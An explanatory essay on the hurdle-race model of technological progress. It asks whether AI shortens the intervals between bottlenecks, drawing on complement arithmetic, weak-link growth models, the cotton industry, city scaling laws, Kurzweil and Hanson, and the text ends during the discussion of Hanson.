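# AI and the hurdle-race model of technological progress

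## What the hurdle-race model says

The hurdle-race model describes long-term technological progress as a series of limiting problems. A civilisation overcomes one, makes some progress and then meets the next, like an athlete clearing a row of hurdles. In the rival model, progress is fairly free until it reaches a single great barrier and stops. The main question about artificial intelligence (AI) under the hurdle-race model is how it affects the pace of progress, and above all whether it shortens the time between bottlenecks, whereas under the rival model it is whether AI can get past the barrier.

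Economic history has many examples of these hurdles. *Limits to Growth* (2004), the thirty-year update of a well-known book on the environmental limits of economic expansion, traces a succession of scarcities. Hunters ran short of wild animals, and farming solved that problem. Farming then fed a population that grew from 10 million to 800 million by 1750, which led to shortages of land and energy. In England, coal replaced wood as the trees vanished, but it brought new practical problems, such as pumping water out of the mines and controlling the fire.

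A classic image of the single barrier appears in the 1972 edition of the same book. Its opening chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, retells a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover its pond on the thirtieth. On the twenty-ninth day half the pond is still open water, and the owner has one day left. The edge of the pond is the only limit in the riddle. Recent writers apply the same idea to technology as a whole. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why astronomers have found no extraterrestrial civilisations, points to flattening growth in the list of the world's fastest supercomputers and argues that even if that slowdown is temporary, technology would eventually reach a fundamental limit. In a personal essay, *Beyond the Plateau*, Willems (2025) suspects that runaway AI progress lies on the far side of "a plateau we cannot cross".

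The essay is conjecture. Because the astronomical argument is about what happens "eventually", a great many hurdles could still be cleared before progress reaches a wall. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the coming decades and whether someone will overcome the next serious obstacle.

### Bottleneck, barrier and interval

A bottleneck is the input or step that currently limits progress, so that improving anything else helps little. Donella Meadows, lead author of the *Limits* books, wrote that growth in a complex system may need hundreds of inputs, but only the most limiting one matters at any given time. In a bakery that lacks yeast, for example, yeast is the bottleneck, because more flour will not make the bread rise.

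Suppose the baker finds a yeast supplier. Output climbs until the oven is full all day. The oven is now the bottleneck, and extra yeast is as useless as extra flour was before. The interval is the time from when one bottleneck starts to limit progress to when the next one does. Here it runs from the start of the yeast shortage to the day the oven began to limit output, so it includes both the search for a supplier and the months of growth before the oven filled up. Meadows advised looking past whatever is abundant to the next factor likely to limit growth, which for the baker means ordering a second oven before the first one becomes the bottleneck.

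A barrier is a limit that stops progress on every route and that nobody overcomes for centuries, if ever. The full oven is not a barrier, because the baker can buy another oven, rent another kitchen or switch to making flatbread on a griddle.

The distinction between a high hurdle and a barrier is clear in principle but hard to apply to an obstacle that has not yet been overcome. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop once it reaches human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list the obstacles they consider plausible but decline to say which would only slow progress and which would hold it on a plateau "for a number of years (or more)". Even a plateau, if it lasts only years, is a high hurdle rather than a barrier by the definitions used here.

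### Fisher and Severini's three worlds

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) roughly formalize the series of bottlenecks, though they do not use the image of a race. They treat long-run technological development as something like growth in productivity, meaning output for a given input. That growth depends on people continuing to overcome bottlenecks by having new ideas, putting them into practice and spreading them. They make four assumptions.

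- Bottlenecks and innovations both appear at a rate proportional to the level of technology already reached, all else being equal.
- A new bottleneck neither adds to that level nor subtracts from it.
- A new innovation does add to it, presumably in proportion to the level already there.
- It takes ever more technology to recognise the next bottleneck, and ever more to create the innovation that breaks it.

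Three possible worlds follow, according to whether bottlenecks (B) or innovations (I) grow faster.

| World | Relative growth | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | B > I | Bottlenecks become more numerous and harder as the world grows more complex, and each innovation takes more time and effort to create and spread. |
| Steady state | B = I | Bottlenecks may still become more numerous and harder, but new ideas keep pace. |
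| Singularity | B < I | Bottlenecks probably still become more numerous and harder, but each innovation makes later ones cheaper, and progress snowballs. |

The hurdles don't get lower in any of these worlds. Even in the singularity world they probably rise, but the runner improves faster. So finding a new, harder bottleneck in AI research doesn't by itself show that progress will slow. In the stagnation world, progress fades because each obstacle takes longer to overcome than the one before. No obstacle stops it permanently, though that might make little practical difference to people living through a very long interval.

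Fisher and Severini place the idea of an intelligence explosion in the singularity world, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's theory that successive technologies follow increasingly steep S-curves. They associate the steady state with economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expect periods of both acceleration and slowdown. They treat the worlds as ideal types, and a society could move from one to another. They say no scientific proof can settle which trajectory to expect.

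Part of that last difficulty arises because the scheme has no units. B and I stand for growth, but it is unclear what one would count. One innovation can clear several bottlenecks, while some bottlenecks take thousands of innovations to clear. AI research is an example of the second case. Genewein and colleagues report that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small changes, and much less from rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Nothing in the inequality determines whether those small changes should count as one innovation or several hundred.

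The scheme also contains no measure of time. A steady state could mean one bottleneck a century or one a month. The assumptions do not set the pace either. Read literally, they imply that a society with twice the technology produces innovations twice as often, each worth twice as much, and so advances four times as fast. The growing demands on each innovation counteract this, but Fisher and Severini do not specify by how much, and which of their worlds results depends on that amount. Genewein and colleagues describe the same opposing effects as two growth rates, which do include time: one for what AI contributes to research and one for the rising effort that further progress requires. They add that the gap between the two is hard to measure reliably in the early phase, when a forecast would be most useful.

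### Three claims that often travel together

People who apply the hurdle-race model to AI tend to combine three claims that each need separate evidence: one bottleneck follows another, the intervals between them are getting shorter, and AI is what is shortening them.

The history of hunting, farming and coal gives reasonable support to the claim that hurdles succeed one another, but not to the claim that the intervals between them shrink, because hurdles set further and further apart would also succeed one another.

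Evidence for shrinking intervals usually comes from measures of growth. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Ian Morris described an index of social development he built for Eastern and Western societies. The index rose by about 900 points between the ice age and modern times. If the current rate of increase continued for a century, it would reach about 5,000, which Morris put at four times the change since the ice age. He also agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that the growth rate has itself risen, with step changes when agriculture and industry arrived.

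This is only indirect evidence about the intervals between bottlenecks, because growth can speed up when bottlenecks are overcome sooner or when overcoming each one brings a larger gain, and an index of development cannot separate the two. Morris also warned that development stagnated or fell for centuries in many times and places, and he saw no reason to expect the recent trend to continue in a straight line.

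The step changes that Morris and Wiblin discussed came long before AI. For the farming era, Wiblin guessed that cities and empires brought better records and more people with the leisure to work on new ideas. Progress can therefore speed up without AI, so a short interval in the 2030s would not by itself show that AI had shortened it. To show that, we would have to compare it with the interval that would have occurred without AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, at least states such a baseline. They think it likely that advanced AI will drive a hundred years' worth of technological development, at roughly the last century's pace, in less than ten years. They base this forecast on an argument about abundant cognitive labour.

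The claims can also diverge in the other direction. AI might shorten one interval and leave the next one long, so that the runner reaches a hurdle early and is then held up there. Genewein and colleagues note that if machines do most cognitive work cheaply, any tasks that still require people become the new economic bottlenecks.

The best-known passage of the DeepMind report contains all three claims. The report does not rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating over the coming years. If it does, the report says, it could be inaccurate to picture a single transformative step when society acquires human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks). It might be more apt to picture "a series of transformative societal changes" brought about by AI-enabled breakthroughs across many areas of science and technology.

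The suggestion is cautious and conditional, since it assumes continued acceleration without trying to establish it. The authors are arguing against the idea of one large jump in progress, not against the single-barrier view, which predicts a major halt. They describe a sequence of advances and treat whether a bottleneck separates each one from the next as an open research question.

### Why bottlenecks are hard to count

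To test directly whether the intervals are shrinking, one would list the bottlenecks, date them and measure the gaps. But the existing lists have little in common. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) concentrates on the genetic code and symbolic language, and treats the troubles of technological societies as later echoes of these. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) divides the bottlenecks to rapid AI adoption into supply-chain, regulatory, technological and knowledge-based ones. Genewein and colleagues name seven bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, including a shortage of training data, the rising difficulty of research and a deliberate slowdown by society, and say the list is not exhaustive.

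On a single timeline, all these entries would show two bottlenecks in the whole history of life and then many within a few decades. Much of this apparent acceleration would arise because authors describe the obstacles of their own day in detail and group those of the remote past under a single heading. *Limits to Growth*, for example, lists earthmoving, mine construction, water pumping, transport and controlled combustion as separate problems of the coal age. The same episode can therefore count as one bottleneck or five, which changes the average interval fivefold.

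Some limits also don't come one at a time. *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel to the original *Limits* book, relies on World3, a computer model of the world economy and environment in which the environmental limits are layered, interlinked and changing. If easing one limit adds to the strain on another, there may be no particular date when one bottleneck gives way to the next. The model's most likely result, if the world system continues without significant change, is overshoot and then collapse, which a list of cleared hurdles would not show.

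The omission matters because the people who draw up such lists belong to societies that got past their hurdles. People remember a bottleneck by the invention that overcame it, such as the plough or the steam pump, so one that held a society down until it declined often has no name. Morris's centuries of stagnation and decline must contain many of these, and leaving them out makes it look as if societies always overcome their bottlenecks. Past success is therefore weaker evidence about the next hurdle than it seems. It also cannot rule out a true barrier, because the first one would have no precedent.

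People have hardly begun to list the bottlenecks that could limit the effects of very capable AI on the wider world. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that people have thought about bottlenecks to the real-world impact of superintelligence, but mostly not in the way its authors have in mind. Some people, including the authors, like to work with economic measures such as GDP growth. These measures avoid the problem of counting bottlenecks, but they hide which one is limiting AI's impact.

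### Thinking time and waiting time

We can study a single interval without a complete list by asking what fills it. Part of the interval is thinking time, which more or faster cognitive work shortens, and the rest is waiting time, which it does not. When the baker needs a second oven, comparing models and redrawing the kitchen are thinking time, and a capable assistant might finish both in an afternoon. The time the builder's mortar takes to dry is waiting time.

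Research has the same mixture. Genewein and colleagues include "real time" among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. Some experiments involve living organisms, the weather, economies or whole societies, which cannot be simulated precisely enough, so the experiments have to run in real time. Building things also takes time. AI researchers that think far faster than people would still have to wait for experimental results, though less so when the experiments run entirely on computers.

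The proportions vary by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because those fields can make a lot of progress through reasoning and simulation. They expect a smaller speedup in high-energy particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The same AI system could therefore greatly shorten one interval but have little effect on another.

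Waiting time can shrink. A simulation accurate enough to replace a laboratory test turns waiting into computing, and a researcher with better hypotheses may need fewer tests. But automating most of the thinking does not eliminate thinking time. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, drawing on the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, argues that steps in producing ideas can themselves become bottlenecks, so automating most of them has a very different effect from automating all of them. A team whose software handles every step but one still moves at the pace of the person who does that step. If software takes over that step too, the waiting time still sets a minimum for the interval.

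## How removing one bottleneck exposes the next

The usual example of one bottleneck exposing another is the British cotton industry of the eighteenth century. Spinners twisted loose fibre into yarn, and weavers turned the yarn into cloth. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver work faster. In the familiar account, weavers then ran short of yarn until James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, Richard Arkwright's water frame and Samuel Crompton's mule mechanised spinning. Spinners then produced more yarn than weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright designed a power loom. The historian O'Brien, in *The Mechanization of English Cotton Textile Production*, dates the power loom's commercial success to Richard Roberts's iron-framed version of 1822.

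| Invention | Date | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle (Kay) | 1733 | |
| Spinning jenny (Hargreaves) | about 1764 | about 31 |
| Power loom (Cartwright) | 1785 | about 21 |
| Iron-framed power loom (Roberts) | 1822 | 37 |

The gaps between patents show no steady trend, and they are only a rough guide to the intervals between bottlenecks, because a patent date does not show when a shortage began. According to O'Brien, the flying shuttle hardly appeared in the cotton industry before the middle of the century, so the yarn shortage may have begun around 1750 rather than in 1733. The next bottleneck, weaving, was in sight by 1784, when a Manchester manufacturer predicted to Cartwright that spinners would soon outrun weavers. That gives a yarn interval of 34 or 51 years, depending on the starting date. The weaving interval lasted at least 38 years, to 1822, and power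 looms could not weave the full range of Lancashire cottons until about 1860. So we can't tell from this case whether the intervals were shrinking.

O'Brien also doubts that each shortage prompted the next invention. The Victorian writer Thomas Ellison claimed that the shuttle doubled a weaver's output. O'Brien puts the gain at 30 per cent for broadcloth and 10 to 17 per cent for narrower and fancy cloths, too little to double the demand for yarn. If a yarn shortage had been driving invention, the share of inventions aimed at preparing and spinning fibre should have risen after 1733. Instead it fell from 46 per cent of recorded textile innovations in 1720–33 to 23 per cent in 1734–53. Nor did inventors turn towards weaving once the spinning machines had spread. The records are incomplete, as O'Brien says, but they give little support to the idea that inventors were responding to shortages,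 even though faster weaving does use more yarn.

### Where inventors look next

The cotton story is one example of a general pattern that the economist Rosenberg (1969) described in *The Direction of Technological Change*. He argued that firms always want lower costs, so this desire cannot explain why they work on a particular problem at a particular time. Most firms start with the machinery they already have and work on whatever limits it most. In a complicated process with many connected parts, improving one part makes the next limit obvious. Rosenberg called the result a compulsive sequence.

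In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited a new steel alloy that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the previous maximum for heavy cuts had been 18 to 22. Existing machine tools could not use that speed because they could not withstand the stresses and their other parts moved too slowly. The rest of the machine now limited cutting speed, so manufacturers had to redesign the structure, transmission and controls.

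How long such a redesign takes depends partly on whether another trade has already solved the problem. In the early 1890s bicycle makers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a forming tool, which was faster than the drills they used to bore out the inside. They sped up the boring with the oil-tube drill, which gunmakers had already used on barrels. But when James Watt needed an accurately bored cylinder for his steam engine, no existing machine could make one, so he hammered a tin cylinder into shape around a block of wood and stuffed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. The engine became commercially practical only when John Wilkinson's boring mill could produce the cylinders.

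Rosenberg warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. His examples also include only problems that somebody solved, so they are better evidence of where inventors look than of how often they succeed.

In his 1983 history of electric power, Thomas Hughes described the same pattern using the military term "reverse salient", a stretch of an advancing front line that has fallen behind the rest. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) recounts that generators, transformers, light bulbs and motors each posed a problem that blocked the next step. Inventors and businesses concentrated on these problems, and several people often reached the same solution independently.

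If five inventors solve a problem at about the same time, a sixth would probably not have made the solution arrive much sooner. Extra research effort helps more when it goes into approaches that nobody else is trying, or into the next bottleneck before it begins to limit output.

### The arithmetic of complements

Suppose a household makes one length of cloth in a ten-hour day, with five hours of spinning and five of weaving. If it buys a machine that spins ten times as fast, spinning takes half an hour, so each length takes 5.5 hours and daily output rises from 1 length to about 1.82. Even an infinitely fast spinning machine could not raise output past 2 lengths a day, because weaving each one would still take five hours.

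If the household now doubles its weaving speed as well, each length takes three hours and output rises from 1.82 to 3.33. If the household had bought the faster loom first, output would have risen only from 1 to 1.33. The same loom adds more than four times as much output once the spinning machine is in place. The limit seems to move because progress in spinning makes further progress in spinning less valuable and progress in weaving more valuable.

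Economists use a more general formula. Let *x* and *y* be two equally weighted inputs, each starting at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can stand in for the other: it is the percentage by which users shift the mix of inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Output *Y* is then:

Y = [½x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this reduces to Y = 2/(1/x + 1/y), the harmonic mean of the two inputs, and gives the same numbers as the household example. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so increasing one while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a ceiling, which depends heavily on σ.

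| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output when one input rises from 1 to 10 | Ceiling if that input grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.41 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 3.16 | none |

An elasticity of zero gives a strict bottleneck, as in the bakery without yeast. At 0.5, the bottleneck is partial. After the tenfold improvement in spinning, a further one per cent improvement in spinning raises output by about 0.09 per cent, while a one per cent improvement in weaving raises it by about 0.91 per cent.

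Computer designers call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If the part of a program that takes up a fraction *p* of its running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If that part takes up half the running time and becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup is again 1.82. The formulas match because in both cases the total time is the sum of the times of successive steps.

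When thinking and waiting happen one after the other, the length of an interval is the sum of the two. If half of the interval is waiting and AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the interval becomes 45 per cent shorter. AI could not shorten it by more than half without also reducing the waiting.

### What is essential yet hard to improve

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended this reasoning to a whole economy in a 2019 work on AI and growth. They built on economist William Baumol's 1960s observation that the sector with the slowest productivity growth can hold back the rest. When machines make some goods very cheaply, a larger share of spending goes to tasks that machines cannot do, and workers move to those tasks. The Gradient quotes the three economists as saying that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

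The Gradient illustrates the point with an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, which is close to the harmonic mean of 100 and 1 (1.98).

The same reasoning applies to the steps of research, including AI research. But in Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, growth can still become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

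However, high spending on a task doesn't prove that it is essential. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earn several times the average wage in India although machines can already pour coffee. Customers pay for a human barista because they are rich enough to want one. Some of the work that survives automation therefore does so because customers prefer humans to do it, and it would not hold up the next discovery.

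Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much these "weak links" have mattered. In their model, production consists of many complementary tasks, but within each task machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A task is automated when machines become as cheap as people, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the gap in their rates of improvement has been at least 3 percentage points a year.

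They then ask what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the historical rate. They estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP, roughly the output from a given combination of labour and equipment) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks rather than improving them at tasks already automated. In the hurdle-race model, giving machines more tasks means repeatedly removing the current bottleneck.

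The figure is provisional. Jones and Tonetti estimated when firms automated each task by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement" and warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

Jones and Tonetti also need a value for the elasticity between tasks. They choose 0.3, citing studies of how easily equipment and labour replace each other across whole industries, which give values from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these values as upper bounds because the estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. In the two-input example, the ceiling would be 1.35 with an elasticity of 0.3 and 5.04 with 0.7, so uncertainty about this number alone can lead to very different forecasts.

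A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. We would expect this if computing were a complement to other inputs, because its price would fall faster than its use grew. Under the model's formula, with an elasticity of 0.3 and everything else unchanged, unlimited computing power for the tasks that computers already do would raise output by only about 1.3 per cent. Large gains have to come from computers taking on tasks that people do now.

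When Jones and Tonetti run the model forward, growth speeds up for at least fifty years, because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. No real economy could do that, so the infinity is best read as the point where the model stops being useful. In both cases growth stays moderate for a long time, because a few slow tasks hold back all the fast ones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links".

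How soon that could happen is disputed. Bayesian Investor, in a blog reply to Jones titled *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), finds much of the analysis sensible but expects annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the paper's fastest scenario. The blogger attributes the difference to automation arriving earlier than Jones assumes. Someone who accepts the arithmetic of weak links can still expect rapid growth if they think AI will automate the remaining links quickly.

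### Evidence from American industry

If complements hold progress back, an industry should progress more slowly when some of its suppliers advance much faster than others. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) looked for this effect in the United States in *Bottlenecks*. In their example, a carmaker needs better batteries, drivetrains and tyres, as well as better software and sensors, to make a much better car. If batteries improve more slowly than the rest, they become the bottleneck, even though they are no worse than before.

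The study covers 462 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. For each one, Acemoglu and colleagues related TFP growth to the average and variance of its suppliers' TFP growth. They added 42 industries outside manufacturing from 1987 to 2007.

A doubling of the variance in progress among an industry's suppliers was associated with total factor productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points lower in that industry. This variance had increased over time. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level.

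Acemoglu and colleagues also calculated the effect of more even progress across industries. If the ten fastest-growing industries had grown 20 per cent more slowly, and the slower half of industries had grown just enough faster to keep the suppliers' average the same, manufacturing productivity growth would have been 0.6 percentage points higher. Their April 2023 draft put the gain at 1.1 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction in their data.

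An outside shock that hit suppliers and customers together could explain this result, so Acemoglu and colleagues made several checks. They used technological trends in other countries to isolate the part of the variance that did not originate in the United States, and found a very similar result. Current variance among suppliers predicted an industry's growth, but future variance did not. Firms also filed fewer patents when progress was uneven across the fields they drew on.

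These checks make coincidence less likely, but they don't settle the matter. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, point out that the main productivity dataset looks very different from other datasets. They repeated the analysis with data they consider better, though less finely divided by industry, and found that uneven progress among suppliers was "if anything, good for growth." They call the harmful effect an intriguing but unproven conjecture.

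Part of the disagreement may come from how detailed the data are. A bottleneck in electronic connectors could go undetected in data for a broad category such as electronics. Alternatively, the detailed data may be misleading. The Gradient cites the study as confirmation that uneven innovation has slowed growth, which is more than the evidence supports.

If slow industries hold back fast ones, as the theory says, a breakthrough in a slow industry should release progress that has been building up elsewhere. This prediction could help decide the matter. In Chicago Booth's article on the study, *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*, the researchers predict that overall productivity will take off rapidly if the lagging industries catch up, though they admit that the prediction may be rash. In the hurdle-race model, such a takeoff would be the quick stretch after a hurdle, and it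 would last until some other input became scarce.

### Intelligence as one input among many

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The underlying question is whether human intelligence is by far the main bottleneck in technological progress or one of many, alongside instruments, factories, energy and materials.

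Making thinking instantaneous could make progress up to 20 times faster if thinking takes up 95 per cent of the time needed, but at most 1.43 times faster if it takes up 30 per cent. If intelligence is the main bottleneck, progress should therefore surge once machines surpass people at enough kinds of thinking. If it is one input among many, other limits would become more important as AI improved, and progress might not surge at all.

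History gives some support to the idea of many bottlenecks. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours. The enormous growth since then came from accumulated knowledge, better tools and larger societies, without requiring individuals to become much cleverer. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades, and no growth explosion followed. Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

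Neither piece of evidence is decisive. Although brains did not grow, many more people were thinking, so total thinking rose enormously. Arithmetic was also only a small part of a researcher's work. A machine that can also choose the hypothesis, plan the work and interpret the result removes many more weak links than a calculator does, so experience with calculators may be a poor guide to its effects.

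People who doubt that the other bottlenecks will last long also point out that societies often find substitutes for a scarce input. Coal replaced wood, and the transistor replaced the bulky, fragile and slow vacuum tube. Acemoglu and colleagues credit the transistor with removing a bottleneck in computers, long-distance telephones and audio amplifiers. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for such substitution. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but human muscle stopped being essential to the task as they moved from working by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a tractor guided by satellite.

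This weakens any forecast that treats today's scarce input as permanent. The ceiling of 2 in the household example assumes that weaving continues at its old speed, and a power loom raises that ceiling. AI might help find such substitutes. But the argument works only if a substitute arrives, and the interval includes the time it takes to develop one. Scientists invented the lithium-ion battery in 1973 and refined it in the 1980s. When the Toyota Prius went on sale in 1997, it still used an older type of battery, which only assisted its petrol engine.

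## Models in which the intervals shrink even without AI

The dates of the cotton inventions show no trend, but several researchers have proposed models in which the intervals between bottlenecks shrink even without AI. Such a model could provide the baseline needed to judge whether AI has shortened an interval.

The closest mathematical version of the hurdle-race model is a theory of cities. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) compared cities of different sizes and derived an equation for their growth. The physicist Geoffrey West, a co-author, extended the argument in his 2017 book *Scale*.

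### Why a growing city needs innovations sooner

The model starts with the resources that a city's people produce in a year, *Y*, and relates them to the population, *N*:

Y = Y₀N^β

Y₀ is a constant and β is an elasticity, meaning that output rises by about β per cent when the population rises by one per cent. If β is 1, a city with twice as many people produces twice as much. If β is 1.15, it produces 2.22 times as much, or 11 per cent more per person.

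The city uses this output in two ways. Supporting one person for a year costs an amount *R*, so upkeep for everyone is RN, which rises in proportion to population. Adding one person costs *E*. Whatever remains after upkeep goes into growth:

E × dN/dt = Y₀N^β − RN

Here dN/dt is the number of people added per year. When β is above 1, output rises faster than upkeep. If a city starts with a surplus, its surplus per person and its percentage growth rate therefore both rise as it grows.

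Suppose β is 1.15, upkeep is small enough to ignore, and the population is at first growing by 2 per cent a year. The first tenfold increase takes about 97 years. By then the growth rate is 1.41 times as high, so the next tenfold increase takes 69 years and the one after that 49. Each step takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. The number of steps is unlimited, but the times add up to only 333 years, so on paper the population becomes infinite in year 333. For a large city, the time left before that point is roughly:

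t = E / [(β − 1) Y₀ N^(β−1)]

No real city reaches that point, because some resource runs short first. If nothing changes, output no longer covers upkeep, and the city stagnates and then collapses. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city can avoid this only through a major innovation that starts a new cycle of growth. But the new cycle starts with a larger population, N, and the time before another innovation is needed varies as N^(1−β). With β at 1.15, the interval for a city ten times larger is 10^(−0.15) times, or 71 per cent of, the earlier one.

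How quickly the intervals shrink depends heavily on β.

| β | Interval after tenfold population growth | Population growth needed to halve the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 81% | about 2,200-fold |
| 1.15 | 71% | about 100-fold |
| 1.27 | 54% | about 13-fold |

Bettencourt and colleagues convert the time to years by assuming that a person takes about 20 years to become productive. This gives roughly 50 years for a city of a million people. They add that actual cycles must be shorter, because the innovation has to come before the population would become infinite. The 50-year figure corresponds to a β of about 1.1. With a β of 1.15, the same approximation gives 17 years.

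Bettencourt and colleagues also do not specify which of R, E and Y₀ an innovation changes, or by how much. The 71 per cent figure holds all three fixed to isolate the effect of population. But an innovation has to change at least one of them, because otherwise the city would stay on its old curve and face the same date. An innovation that only raised output per person would bring the date closer.

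The model also falls short of a forecast of progress. Its equation gives the time by which an innovation must arrive, but doesn't describe how people find one or how long that takes. The time allowed for each innovation shrinks, so a society that took equally long to clear every hurdle would eventually miss one.

### What the city data show

Bettencourt and colleagues estimated β for many quantities, mostly by comparing metropolitan areas in the United States, with further data from Europe and China.

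| Quantity | Cities and year | β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331 in the US, 2001 | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 |
| GDP | 196 in the EU, 1999–2003 | 1.26 | 1.09–1.46 |
| GDP | 295 in China, 2002 | 1.15 | 1.06–1.23 |
| Total wages | 361 in the US, 2002 | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 |
| Bank deposits | 267 in the US, 1996 | 1.08 | 1.03–1.11 |
| Housing | 316 in the US, 1990 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.01 |
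| Road surface | 29 in Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 |

Wealth and invention rise faster than population, individual needs such as housing rise in proportion to it, and infrastructure rises more slowly because people share it. Serious crime (exponent 1.16) and new AIDS cases (1.23) also rise faster than population, which suggests that more contact between people is the common cause. People also walk faster in bigger cities.

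The pattern holds fairly well across cities at a single point in time, but the growth equation also requires each city to follow the same curve as it grows. A city of one million that grows to ten million over several decades need not come to resemble today's cities of ten million. The equation also converts every surplus into population growth. That reasonably described poor farming societies, but over the last century or so wealth has grown faster than population.

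The direct evidence for shortening cycles comes mainly from one city, New York. Its population grew in successively shorter bursts of faster-than-exponential growth, with brief slowdowns between them. The formula fits the lengths of these bursts well when β is 1.09, which is at the bottom of the range for American wages and implies that the intervals shrink slowly. Bettencourt and colleagues say their accelerating cycles agree with observed "waves of technological change", but they cite Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for those waves, so the two works are not independent confirmations.

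They expected the conclusions to carry over to companies, but West's later work did not support this. *An intriguing take on complexity*, a review of his book *Scale*, reports that the key attributes of companies typically grow less than in proportion to size. The hurdle-race model needs what holds for cities to hold for a whole civilisation too, and the result for companies shows that this is not safe to assume.

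West has nevertheless applied the argument to the world. When the global population was passing seven billion, the Santa Fe Institute reported that he had told a conference that people would eventually need the equivalent of an industrial revolution "every year", which he considered plainly unsustainable. Population growth alone would not produce that situation on Earth. With β at 1.15 and the 17-year starting figure, the interval falls to one year only when the population reaches about 150 trillion, and with β at 1.1 the required population is vastly larger. The intervals would have to shrink that far for some other reason, for example because each innovation makes the whole economy grow faster.

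### Kurzweil's S-curves

In Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, each technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then plateaus as it nears its limits. Another technology then takes over, building on what came before. Fisher and Severini quote his description of the result as "a cascade of S-curves", in which each curve is steeper than the last and the overall trend is exponential. In the hurdle-race model, each plateau is a bottleneck, and the next technology clears it.

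Exponential growth does not require shrinking intervals, however. Suppose each technology makes computers a thousand times faster before it levels off, and each lasts 30 years. Computing speed then doubles about every three years, even though the interval between technologies stays the same. The later curves look steeper on a linear scale only because going from a thousand to a million is a larger increase than going from one to a thousand. If each technology instead lasted half as long as its predecessor, the intervals would be 30, 15, 7.5 years and so on, and an infinite series of technologies would fit into 60 years.

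A long record of exponential improvement in computer chips, which Kurzweil uses as a template for technology in general, is therefore consistent with constant intervals. But his claim is stronger. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that he extrapolates the rate of progress itself towards the Singularity. To support that, he needs evidence about how often major advances occur, which lists of historical milestones are meant to provide.

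### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson avoided such lists by using estimates of total world output. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes two million years of history as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant |
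|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

World output doubled roughly nine times in the hunting mode and between seven and eight times in the farming mode. Because these numbers are similar, the length of each mode depended mostly on how long a doubling took. Nine doublings of 224,000 years take about two million years, while seven or eight doublings of 909 years take about 6,900. The intervals between modes shrink because output grows more than a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before.

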